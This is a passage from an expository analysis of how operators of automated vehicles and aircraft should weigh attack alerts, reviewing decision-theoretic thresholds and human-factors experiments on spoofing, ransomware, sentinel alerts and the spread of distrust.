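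When an attack error carries a loss of 20, against 1 for an ordinary error, obeying every alert is only about 3 per cent better than ignoring them all. The sentinel is useful mainly as a signal to ask for the check. After an alert, the check lowers the operator's expected loss from 0.15 to about 0.04, so halting the vehicle for it is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than about a tenth of that from an ordinary error. Cazares shows the same effect for cargo, where a second scanner raises the share of true alarms from 15 to 78 per cent.

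These results depend on the check being independent. Suppose it runs on a computer the attacker controls, and he makes it give a clear result on every attacked mission. A clear result then leaves p at about 2 per cent, but the operator, who thinks the check is independent, believes p is 0.2 per cent and hands control back. Over 100,000 missions, with a loss of 20 for each attack error, her policy loses 2,831, slightly more than if she had never looked at an alert. If the attacker can also stop the sentinel from raising alerts about attacks, every remaining alert is false. Driving manually after each alert would then lose 3,447, while ignoring the alerts would lose 2,798.

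A shared intruder makes clear results worthless, but independence can also fail without an attacker. If an outdated map causes the sentinel's false alarms and the second check uses the same map, both will raise false alarms on the same sound missions. In the extreme case, where every false alarm repeats, a second alarm is worthless as evidence, and p after it is about 1.7 per cent instead of 26.

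Asking a person doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a human's independence from a machine weakens with exposure, and that designers have to protect it. It cites an experiment in which people who had read an AI assistant's output adopted its assumptions. One remedy it discusses is for people to form a judgement before they see the machine's answer. An operator could estimate the vehicle's position from the camera picture before looking at the map, since seeing the map first may make an ambiguous junction look like the right one.

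Manual control can fail for the same reason as the check. The 15 per cent error rate assumes the operator has accurate information. If she relies on the falsified map and makes the errors the attacker intends as often as the vehicle would, both options lose 8 on a compromised mission. The vehicle still drives better on an intact mission, so taking over is the worse choice at every p below 100 per cent. Halting the vehicle might still help.

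Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose her camera is sound and the false map raises her error rate on compromised missions to 25 per cent, with each of those errors also counting as a loss of 20. She should then take over only when p exceeds about 4 per cent, and a single alert would no longer be enough. An operator needs to know what her own driving depends on before she decides that a doubt is serious enough to take over.

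### When nobody can say what p is

The attack rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption with no data behind it. A pump manufacturer can count failures, but attacks on a particular vehicle are rare, victims may conceal them, and attackers change their methods. Axelsson concedes that the probabilities in the intrusion calculation are subjective and leaves measuring them to future work.

The size of a loss doesn't show how likely the failure was. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. From the size of that loss, Srivastava and Sah infer that the deployment had about a 98 per cent chance of failing. But this treats the loss on one bad day as if it were the average loss. A deployment with a 1 per cent chance of failing would have lost just as much on the day it failed.

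A partial answer is that the operator doesn't need to know p itself, only whether it is above or below the threshold. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* took this approach to a proposed US rule on travel documents at land borders, because existing data and methods could not support an estimate of the rule's benefits. The report set out a break-even analysis, which calculates how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. Judging whether attackers strike more than one mission in 1,150 is often easier than estimating the exact rate.

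An independent check makes the exact attack rate matter even less. If attack errors carry a penalty of 20, it is correct to rely on the system after a clear result and take over after a second alarm for any attack rate between about one mission in 20,000 and one in 120. People whose estimates of the attack rate differ by a factor of a hundred could therefore still agree on what to do.

Some would draw a different conclusion from the lack of data. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and notes the temptation to guard against the worst case. The formal version is the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the ground vehicle, the worst case is a compromise. If each attack error counts as a loss of 20, a compromised vehicle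 loses an average of 8 per mission and the operator loses 0.15, so under this rule she should drive.

Because p does not appear in that comparison, the rule requires her to drive on every mission, with or without an alert. Over 100,000 missions she would lose 15,000, more than five times the loss from always relying on the vehicle. The rule also requires her to drive when every error counts as a loss of 1, since 0.40 is still worse than 0.15. It would forbid nearly all automation, because somebody could conceivably alter nearly any of it to do worse than a person.

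Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, raised this kind of objection against John Rawls, whose theory of justice uses the maximin rule. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you can reach in time only by plane. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a crash, so under the rule you must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the other one. You could never cross a street or drive over a bridge either. Harsanyi grants that the rule sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only where calculating expected values would lead to much the same ones. The two methods do agree in this way for the ground vehicle after an alert when attack errors carry a penalty of 20.

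A defender of the rule can fairly object to the examples, because maximin is meant for cases without statistics, and there are statistics on plane crashes and road accidents. But the objection doesn't make the rule suitable for operators. Nobody has good statistics on most ways of tampering with a machine, so the rule would apply more firmly to a form of sabotage the less anyone knew about it.

The rule also may not give a clear answer. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, complains that worst-case thinking considers only half of the costs and benefits and can support any position or its opposite. Manual control has worst cases too: the operator's delayed camera picture could freeze as the vehicle reaches the bridge, or somebody could have tampered with the joystick. If she imagines those outcomes as vividly as the falsified map, the rule no longer gives her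 a reason to take over.

There are more moderate ways to be cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for attending to bad scenarios. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if imprecise probabilities were unfavourable. Risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The benchmark can accommodate both. A risk-avoidant operator can count an attack error as 40 instead of 20, which lowers her threshold to about 0.8 per cent. An ambiguity-averse operator who can say only that p lies between 0.5 and 5 per cent can use 5 per cent. She should then take over if an attack error counts as 20, but carry on if every error counts as 1.

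This works only if she can set an upper limit on p below 100 per cent. Otherwise, deciding by the least favourable value is the worst-case rule again. Hopster, writing about the precautionary principle, says that a catastrophe should be minimally plausible before anybody takes precautions against it, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". For the operator, this means asking who could have reached the navigation software and whether anything about her vehicle suggests that they did. The answers won't give her an exact p, but they may rule out the values at which she would have to take over.

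## What operators do when an attack is possible: the experiments

Based on the figures used so far, an operator who receives an attack alert should often leave her vehicle in control and look for an independent check. Several research groups have tested what people do in roughly this position. In most of these experiments the simulated system misbehaved, so participants may have lost trust because of what they saw rather than because an attack was possible. One experiment also included alerts about a vehicle that was working properly.

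### A false alert about a sound vehicle

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, had 32 Air Force officers supervise an unmanned ground vehicle through eight mission scenarios, with a sentinel to warn them of attacks. Some scenarios included a simulated cyberattack and some included an alert, and the two did not always go together. The researchers measured the officers' suspicion and scored each officer and the sentinel as a team, based on how desirable the officer's decision was and how long it took.

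Suspicion rose when an attack and an alert came together, but not when an alert came alone. When alerts were false, 95.3 per cent of officers' responses were highly desirable. When an attack came without an alert, officers grew more suspicious, looked for more information, took longer to respond and varied widely in their decisions. The researchers classed 17.2 per cent of these responses as less desirable and 21.9 per cent as over-reliance.

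These percentages are consistent with 64 responses to each kind of scenario, which would mean two per officer. If so, 61 of the 64 responses to a false alert were highly desirable. When the sentinel missed an attack, 11 responses were less desirable and 14 showed over-reliance. So these officers made far more mistakes by trusting a compromised vehicle than by doubting a sound one. Gay and colleagues note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems, so civilians might respond differently.

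The false-alert result is probably the best evidence against the idea that the mere possibility of an attack undermines confidence. But an alert could have made the officers slightly more suspicious without the experiment detecting it. When 32 people are each compared with themselves, a standard test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of half a standard deviation, but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation.

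The officers could also look at the vehicle. Gay, in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, concludes that alerts can prompt a wider search for information, which may then lead to suspicion. If the vehicle is sound, the search finds nothing odd and may reassure the operator. A questionnaire completed after the search would miss any suspicion that the alert initially caused. An operator whose console gives her little to check might have more trouble resolving her doubt.

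Officers who work with an attack-detection aid already know that attacks are possible, so the comparison is between officers who received a specific alert and officers who had only a general awareness of the threat. It can't show how either group would compare with officers who had never thought about attacks.

(A conference paper, *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (2017), also found that sentinel alerts alone do not create suspicion. It describes the same programme of research as the dissertation in almost the same words, so it shouldn't count as a replication.)

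### Does suspicion make operators perform worse?

In the ground vehicle experiment, higher suspicion was correlated with worse team performance. The correlation could have several explanations, because the experimenters controlled which scenarios had attacks and alerts but not how suspicious participants became. It therefore doesn't establish that suspicion does harm or that designers should try to prevent it.

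An attack can both raise suspicion and lower performance. When a vehicle leaves its route, the officer becomes suspicious and also faces a harder decision. Suppose officers always score 90 without an attack and 60 with one, however suspicious they are. If their suspicion averages 2 out of 5 without an attack and 4 with one, suspicion and performance will have a strong negative correlation across all scenarios, even though suspicion has no effect on the score.

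Poor performance may also cause suspicion, because an officer who spends a minute unable to decide what to do has time to wonder whether somebody is causing the trouble.

The performance score also includes response time, and the active thinking in suspicion takes time. If one officer halts a compromised vehicle at once and another checks the evidence for forty seconds before halting it, the second scores lower even though he made the same decision for better reasons. Part of the correlation may reflect this delay, which matters in some missions but is trivial in others.

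The dissertation makes the role of response time harder to interpret. Gay found a significant negative correlation between suspicion and response time, and a direct relationship between response time and team performance. If time was measured in seconds, the more suspicious officers responded faster. But in the 2019 paper, officers grew suspicious and took longer when an attack came without an alert. The two findings agree if the dissertation scored time so that a higher number meant a faster response. They could also agree if time was measured in seconds, provided that attacks slowed everyone down but the more suspicious officers were faster within each scenario. Gay suggests that suspicion may affect performance through response time, which is possible under either explanation.

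To measure the effect of suspicion, experimenters would have to vary it independently of the vehicle's behaviour. They could tell a random half of the officers that intruders had recently compromised similar vehicles, then give everyone the same missions. If the warned officers became more suspicious and performed worse than the others, that would be much stronger evidence that the warning had done harm.

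### A hacked screen in a car that drives normally

Sometimes an operator can see that an intruder has got into one part of a system but has to guess about the rest. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, created this situation in a driving simulator. They recruited 38 drivers, one of whom withdrew with simulator sickness. Each driver made three 12-minute trips in a conditionally automated car, starting in a replica of Coventry and then joining a motorway. While the car drove itself, they did a word-search puzzle on a clipboard. They could take over whenever they liked, but the car never prompted them to.

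One trip went normally. In another, the displays didn't show the car's turn signals when it overtook a vehicle, which the researchers call a silent failure. In the remaining trip, a ransom message appeared on the touchscreen as the car began to overtake. It addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data, which drivers had typed into the same screen at the start of the experiment. A button marked "Pay after my trip" brought back the map. The automation drove equally well in all three trips.

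Drivers therefore had clear evidence of an attack on the screen but none of an attack on the driving software. Some changed what they did, although their trust in the situation, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the three trips. Their general trust in automation was also much the same before and after the experiment.

| | Normal trip | Missing turn signals | Ransom demand |
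|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who took over | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Drivers who went back to the puzzle | – | 32 | 24 |

If drivers were equally likely to take over on a normal trip and on a trip with a ransom demand, the chance that all nine takeovers would fall on the same trip would be 1 in 256. So the ransom demand very probably made some drivers take over. The difference between nine and six takeovers could easily be due to chance, although according to the paper's abstract, drivers took over more often after the ransomware. Of the 33 drivers with usable driving data from the ransom trip, 24 left the car in control.

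Drivers who took over after either failure reported less trust than drivers who didn't. This fits the idea that trust leads to reliance, but the drivers answered the questions after each trip, so those who had taken over may have reported low trust partly because it explained what they had done.

The puzzle results are harder to interpret because the ransom demand would distract even a driver who had complete confidence in the car. Payre and colleagues suggest that engagement in a side task could measure trust, and significantly fewer drivers returned to the puzzle after the demand. But a driver who is worried about her email password may stop looking for words without doubting the steering.

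Drivers who took over after the ransom demand steered less steadily than those who left the automation on. Their median variation in steering angle was about three times as large. One driver crashed about four seconds after seeing the demand and taking over. A single crash is little evidence of how large the risk is, but the automation was working properly, so this driver would have been safer leaving it on.

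The nine takeovers could still have been reasonable, because an intruder who controls the touchscreen may be able to reach other computers in the car, and the drivers couldn't tell whether this one had. The experiment shows what the doubt led drivers to do, but not how likely they thought an attack on the steering was.

### Airline pilots whose systems give false alarms

The largest losses of trust occurred when the attacked system gave false information. In *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 each flew a simulator alone. After a familiarisation flight, they flew three flights of about half an hour, each with a different simulated radio attack. They knew the study concerned cyberattacks on aircraft, but not which systems the attacks would affect or when. An experimenter interviewed them after each flight.

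One attack affected the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which warns crews that they are too close to terrain. False radar pulses triggered its "pull up" warning about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. Another attack created imaginary aircraft on the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and can issue instructions to climb or descend. The experimenters tried to trigger ten TCAS alerts per flight. The remaining attack set off no alarm. It replaced the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, with one that led to a point about two kilometres further along.

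| System attacked | What pilots did | Reported at least some distrust | Said they would trust it later in the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPWS | 12 switched it off; 18 landed with the alarm on | 29 of 30 | 0 of 12 |
| TCAS | 15 turned off its instructions; 11 switched it off entirely | 29 of 30 | 4 of 26 |
| Glideslope | 26 abandoned the first approach | 23 of 30 | 1 of 26 |

(Another passage in the paper gives 18 pilots as having switched off the GPWS. The log of their actions gives 12, and 18 is exactly the number who landed with the alarm sounding, so the passage has probably swapped the two groups.)

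Most pilots initially acted on false warnings, even though they expected some kind of cyberattack. When the terrain alarm sounded, 20 of the 30 broke off their first approach, and many described this as an automatic response to procedure. Seven of the ten who landed anyway had identified the alarm as false, and five attributed their decision to good weather. All but one pilot followed TCAS climb and descent instructions for as long as they left them on. On average, they followed 4.5 false instructions before turning the instructions off.

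This is some evidence that expecting an attack does not by itself stop professionals from relying on a system. The evidence is limited because pilots must obey these alarms and ignoring a real one could kill everyone on board, so a pilot who thought an alarm was probably false might still obey it. Smith and colleagues asked pilots about trust only after each attack, so they couldn't show whether expecting an attack had already lowered their trust. The familiarisation flight would have been a good time to ask, because the pilots already knew what the study was about and all the systems were working.

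Pilots had good reason to switch systems off by the time they did. Some said they normally saw one collision-avoidance instruction a year at most, so four or five in half an hour were almost certainly false. If a pilot flies 400 times a year and gets one real instruction, the chance of a real one on any given flight is about 1 in 400. Pilots who turned the instructions off gave up protection against that small risk to avoid repeated steep manoeuvres, which can injure people in the cabin and bring the aircraft close to others. Those who also switched off the traffic display gave up more protection, but further alerts no longer distracted them.

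The pilots' distrust was largely accurate, so this was not clearly disuse. The distrust could still be dangerous later. Smith and colleagues note that the terrain around the simulated airport was mostly flat and that some pilots knew the airport. In mountains, they add, a pilot without terrain warnings would have much less protection. The attacks also worked for only a limited time. Most pilots landed on their second approach after the terrain and glideslope attacks, and only the TCAS attack disrupted much of the flight.

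Pilots who worked out the source of the trouble could limit their distrust to it. Some correctly blamed the ground equipment for the false glideslope and did not distrust the aircraft. Of the 26 who abandoned their first approach, eight used the same landing system again but only for lateral guidance, because they thought they had isolated the fault. Eleven others switched from the landing system to satellite or radar guidance because they couldn't identify the problem precisely.

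The experiment's design limits how far these results apply to a real cockpit. The pilots had no second crew member and did not use Airbus controls. Eight of the 30 pilots said the set-up limited them heavily, and 18 said it limited them somewhat. All of them faced the attacks in the same order, so experience with one may have affected how they responded to the next. Still, after each attack, at least 27 said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft.

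The study also had no comparison group in which ordinary faults caused the same symptoms. Most pilots handled the attacks much as they would have handled faults, and they might have switched off the TCAS just as quickly if a broken circuit had caused its five false instructions. The distrust ratings therefore can't show how much of the distrust was due to the attack being deliberate rather than to the system misbehaving.

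### Spoofing that nobody announces

An attack can also succeed without the operator considering that one is happening. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had 30 student pilots fly three flights in a simulated Cessna with falsified navigation data and no alarms. Before the flights, the pilots' confidence in GPS averaged 4.78 on a scale from 1 to 6.

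On the flight from Naples to Fort Myers, Florida, false distances and headings would lead a pilot who followed them to the wrong airport. On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the displayed speed was too high and the heading led to the parallel runway. On a short flight from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed dropped to zero. The students could have caught the errors by comparing displays. On the first flight, the map still showed the aircraft's true position because the researchers could not falsify it. On the other two, the backup airspeed indicator and the engine instruments were still correct.

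All the students seem to have begun by assuming that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. They took 47 seconds on average to respond, and the most experienced group was about ten seconds faster than the beginners. (The paper's significance test uses a threshold that does not fit three groups totalling 30 pilots, so the gap is best read as describing only this sample.) More experienced students were also better at keeping control of the flight and more likely to radio for help when unsure. Students who responded faster had not always identified the cause.

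Durieux and colleagues interpret the results as showing a general lack of awareness of spoofing, and describe many students as seeking evidence that confirmed their first guess. They stress that their observations of such biases are exploratory, because a single analyst coded each pilot's behaviour and nobody had validated the codes.

The students' first guess may also have been reasonable. Aircraft measure indicated airspeed from air pressure, so a counterfeit satellite signal would not normally change it. On two of the three flights, the simulator falsified this reading, so a broken airspeed instrument explained what the students saw better than spoofing did. Even on the flight to Fort Myers, a student in Florida would have known of many more cases of faulty instruments than of attacks on light aircraft. If the students made a mistake, it was keeping their first guess after other instruments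 contradicted it.

In the questionnaire, students who rated their understanding of the risks of GPS more highly tended to have more confidence in it, with a correlation of 0.71. This is weak evidence, because the confidence score seems to come from five questions, one of which asked about understanding of the risks, so part of the correlation may come from comparing that answer with itself. Students who are sure of themselves may also give high ratings to everything. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people who know a system can be attacked trust it less.

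Nobody measured the students' confidence again after the flights, so the study can't show whether spoofing lowered it. In an earlier study of professional pilots, *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and Rostalski, 2018), trust in the attacked system fell after the attack. Durieux and colleagues report that those pilots averaged 5.59 out of 6 for confidence in GPS, and suggest that they scored higher than the students because they had more expertise.

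Gontar and colleagues also studied the effect of a warning. In Smith and colleagues' summary of the findings, pilots under attack lost some of their capacity to monitor the flight, and warnings could help reduce this loss. A warning may help an operator when the attack is real because it gives her an explanation for what she sees, which the students in the Cessna did not have.

### Operators as attack detectors

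Some researchers try to turn the operator's doubt into a check on the system. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) studied whether people could help a drone's control system detect GPS spoofing by working out where the drone was. People are good at finding and locating things by sight, and existing techniques for detecting spoofing have known problems. The researchers built an interactive test bed and ran an experiment to evaluate the idea.

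If the navigation system places a drone over a river crossing while its camera shows a car park, the operator has evidence about the drone's position that doesn't depend on the satellite signal. Comparing the camera picture with the reported position works less well over open sea or identical fields, and it fails if the intruder also controls the picture. Operators also have to look for an attack, which differs from wondering about one while supervising a mission. Doing this task well would show that people can resolve a doubt about position, but not whether the doubt makes them stop relying on the drone.

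Researchers at the University of Virginia, two of whom co-wrote the ground vehicle study, planned a drone experiment on what pilots do after an alert. It was part of a Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) project that had a sponsor in the US Department of Defense. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes the set-up. A pilot uses a small fixed-wing drone to search enemy territory for injured troops after a battle. An adversary may have hidden malicious code in the control software. The code alters the drone's waypoints and may also falsify the pilot's display so that the drone seems to be on course. The sentinel runs on a separate computer and compares data from different parts of the system.

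After an alert, the pilot can restore the original waypoints, switch to manual guidance, replace the navigation module, land the drone or call in another one. He can also ignore the alert or abandon the mission. For some options the sentinel predicts how well the drone will work afterwards and how long recovery will take, with a margin of error for each. The pilot may test a repair before relying on it. Testing takes time while injured people are waiting, but Kim and colleagues expected it to dispel doubts about the repair. They also planned to tell pilots in some scenarios how many similar attacks had occurred, which would give them at least a rough idea of the attack rate.

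The plan had 12 scenarios, three for each combination of attack and alert. It varied ten factors at once, including the terrain, the battery level and the number of drones. This is an efficient way to find which factors matter most, but it is poor at measuring how two factors work together, and the ground vehicle study had found that the combination of attack and alert was what mattered. The drone searched open ground in four of the six scenarios where the sentinel was right and shielded ground in four of the six where it was wrong, so terrain could partly explain any difference in how pilots behaved when the sentinel was wrong.

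SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the experiment went ahead with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The researchers wanted to test whether a pilot with a sentinel would choose better recovery measures than either would alone. After each mission, the pilots recorded which response they had chosen, why, and how confident they were in it. These records can show how pilots weigh a better repair against a faster one. The behaviour most relevant to the effect of doubt on trust would be how often pilots tested or repaired a drone after a false alert, because doubt then makes them spend time on a sound drone even if they never abandon it.

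Kim and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, operators without special preparation could not respond to a detected attack in time or reliably choose among the remedies. They attribute this to unfamiliarity with attacks, with the recovery technology, and with the possibility that an attacker will react to the operator's actions. So an operator who responds badly to an alert may believe it about as much as she should and still not know what to do.

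### What changed in each experiment

The studies differ in what went wrong and in what participants knew about it, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between them.

| Study | Sample | Was anything wrong? | What participants were told | Trust or suspicion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and colleagues, false alert | 32 officers | No | A sentinel alert | The alert alone did not raise suspicion | 95.3% of responses highly desirable |
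| Gay and colleagues, missed attack | The same officers | Simulated attack on the vehicle | No alert | Suspicion rose | 21.9% of responses showed over-reliance |
| Payre and colleagues, ransom demand | 37 drivers | Hacked screen, sound driving | The ransom demand on the screen | No significant change on questionnaires | 9 took over, against 0 on the normal trip |
| Smith and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | Simulated attacks on three systems | That the study concerned cyberattacks | 23 to 29 pilots reported distrust, depending on the attack | 12 switched off GPWS and 11 TCAS |
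| Durieux and colleagues | 30 student pilots | Falsified flight data | No warning of spoofing | 4.78 out of 6 beforehand, not measured afterwards | All first assumed an instrument failure |

Trust fell most clearly where participants saw the attacked system misbehave. When drivers received a ransom demand, the driving software showed no sign of trouble, and a minority of them took over while average trust ratings hardly changed. When the alert was false, the vehicle was working properly and suspicion did not measurably rise. The convoy experiment with the possibly hacked route planner fits this pattern. But the samples, tasks and measures differ too much for the table to be used to compare how much each kind of doubt matters.

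There seems to be no published experiment, including among the more recent ones, that changes only a warning about tampering while the system stays sound, and that also includes operators who have heard nothing about attacks. The false alerts in the ground vehicle study come closest. *Integrity-Based Trust Violations within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, had noted that research on trust in automation dealt only with failures of competence, and argued that it should also examine violations of integrity. (The thesis takes "integrity" from the literature on trust between people, but it names cyber warfare as one reason why operators might come to perceive such violations.)

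To run such an experiment, researchers could randomly assign operators to read either a bulletin about tampering or one of the same length about routine maintenance, then have both groups supervise the same vehicle, which would have nothing wrong with it. They would measure suspicion, how often people took over, and trust before and after the bulletin. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in trust, they would need about 175 people in each group, several times as many as took part in any of the simulator studies above. They should also let only half of each group check the vehicle's position against an independent source. If the warning lowered trust only among people who couldn't check, that would suggest that the officers in the ground vehicle study stayed calm because they could see for themselves that the vehicle was fine.

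## How doubt spreads to sound components and outlasts its cause

When a component misleads an operator, her doubt can spread to other components and persist after its cause has gone. Experimenters test for spread by measuring trust in the components that never failed, and for persistence by measuring trust in the failed component once it works again. Most of the experiments concern spread. The best-documented case of persistence comes from airliners that have flown through counterfeit satellite signals, though it is often unclear there whether the cause has gone.

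### One bad aid among good ones

Suppose a car's adaptive cruise control, which maintains the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, stops working properly. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated systems, although none of them has failed. This loss of trust in sound systems is called the pull-down effect. Lopez (2022) uses this example to explain the two trust strategies in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*.

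In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice asked 36 people to watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants tended to treat the two aids as one system, so an unreliable aid lowered their trust in a reliable one. But one bad aid was half of the automation in this study, so some loss of confidence in the whole is easy to understand.

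*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments that added more reliable aids. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, and only one aid was ever unreliable, with a reliability of 70 per cent. The pull-down effect appeared in both experiments. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more strongly than misses did, perhaps because misses are easier to overlook. Rice was an author of all three studies, so these are not independent replications.

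Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys. In the first, 94 Americans imagined a flight. In half the scenarios, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot blamed the automation and said there was no emergency. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. In the second survey, 120 people imagined a hire car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Trust was lower after the imagined failure in both surveys. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the devices that had not failed.

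The surveys are weaker evidence than the gauge experiments. Respondents didn't have to rely on any of the devices, and the main statistical test averaged trust over all five, including the one that had failed, so most of the drop could have come from that device. Even a real drop in trust in the other four might have been sensible, since a hire company that hands over a car with a faulty warning light may also have neglected the brakes.

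### When it is reasonable to doubt the other components

The hire car shows what matters here, which is whether the components have something in common that could have gone wrong. Suppose one component has failed. Let s be the probability that whatever spoiled it has also spoiled a second component, and b the probability that the second one is bad for some other reason. The probability that the second component is bad is then

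s + (1 − s) × b.

If b is 2 per cent and the two components have nothing in common, the figure stays at 2 per cent and the operator should trust the second component as much as before. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they share the cause, the figure rises to 51 per cent.

On a ground vehicle, the map position and the displayed speed might both come from one satellite receiver. If the operator learns that the receiver is accepting counterfeit signals, she should doubt both readings. The counterfeit signals don't affect the wheel counter, which has its own sensor. But an intruder in the computer that feeds all three displays would give her reason to doubt the wheel count too.

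This makes spread easier to justify when the doubt concerns integrity. A worn-out sensor can't damage the sensor beside it, whereas someone who has altered one file had access to the machine and may have altered others. The gauge experiments used ordinary unreliability, and the experimenters set each aid's reliability separately, so s was zero. The results show that people sometimes spread distrust when they shouldn't. It is still unknown whether people would spread it further after tampering, or would adjust it to what the components share.

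Experienced operators may be better at limiting their distrust to the faulty component. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues in which 13 current and retired fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, the pilot watched four drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One of the drones was unreliable in four scenarios, and all of them worked perfectly in the other two.

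The pilots' trust in the reliable drones was not significantly lower when an unreliable drone flew with them, but the unreliable drone added to the pilots' workload. Lyons and colleagues had also given some drones different names and apparent capabilities to see whether this would help pilots tell them apart, but it made no significant difference.

Lyons told Dolan that the study needs replication because it was small. With 13 pilots, it could reliably detect only a large shift in trust, of about 0.85 of a standard deviation or more. It also had no novices, so it can't show that expertise made the difference. The pilots' four drones may have been easier to tell apart than the eight identical gauges shown to students. Still, these were trained people doing something close to their job, and the result is evidence that the pull-down effect isn't inevitable.

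### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

The persistence of doubt is easiest to see with alarms, which people depend on in two ways. They comply with an alarm when they act on it, and they rely on its silence when they assume that no alarm means nothing is wrong. False alarms give them reason to comply less, and missed attacks give them reason to rely less on silence. An operator whose sentinel often gives false alarms but has never missed an attack could reasonably stop halting the vehicle at every alert and still be at ease when there are no alerts.

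*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews how people respond to unreliable alarms. Operators who know that a system's alarms are right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time tend to comply with about that share of them. This is often a poor strategy, though it looks like good calibration. If a quarter of alarms are right, and obeying a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, an operator who obeys a random quarter of them makes the right decision 62.5 per cent of the time, while one who ignores them all is right 75 per cent of the time. The review also found that operators check unreliable alarms more often and so respond more slowly, and that when they have no way to check, they tend to obey every alarm or none.

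The experiment tested 51 volunteers, recruited at a university, who played junior security analysts. Each reviewed 50 alarms about logins from two cities too far apart for one person to have travelled between logins, and decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior analyst. A handbook explained how to tell attacks from harmless causes, such as a private network that disguises a user's location. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. Nobody told the participants how reliable the detector was or whether their decisions were right.

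| Median per participant | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks passed on | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real (precision) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Share of decisions that were correct | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Minutes taken | 13.4 | 18.8 |

(The paper's abstract gives the drop in precision as 47 per cent. It is 47 percentage points, or about 59 per cent.)

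Most of the drop in precision would have occurred even if both groups had judged alerts equally well, because the second group saw more false alarms. On average, the first group passed on 78 per cent of real attacks and, judging from its precision, roughly 20 per cent of false alarms. At the same rates, the second group's precision on its seven real attacks and 43 false alarms would have been about 0.39. Its actual median was 0.33 and its mean was 0.42, so there is little sign that it was worse at telling attacks from harmless logins.

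Its members did take about 40 per cent longer. They may have been checking the detector's claims more carefully, or they may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. The difference in the share of attacks caught was not significant, though the means (0.78 and 0.69) are consistent with a moderate decline.

These participants also did not learn to ignore the detector, although Axelsson expected security staff to do so. One reported passing on many doubtful alarms so that no threat would go unnoticed. But they worked for less than an hour, and needless referrals had no consequences for them. The researchers did not measure trust in the detector or test what would happen if it later improved, so the experiment can't show whether caution outlasts the false alarms that caused it.

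### How a false position gets into an airliner

Airline crews have had years of false alarms. GPS spoofing became a serious problem for civil flights in September 2023, first over northern Iraq. A year later, a volunteer group of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials published a long account of it, OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). People in international flight operations use OPSGROUP to share information.

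The workgroup estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. (OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), which announced the report, calls this a 500 per cent increase, but it is 400 per cent.) Almost all of it came from military units trying to divert drones and missiles, and the workgroup found no case of anyone targeting a civil aircraft. Crews therefore face deliberate deception aimed at others. They don't have to worry that an attacker is waiting for their most vulnerable moment, as the operator of the ground vehicle might, and they often know in advance where spoofing is likely.

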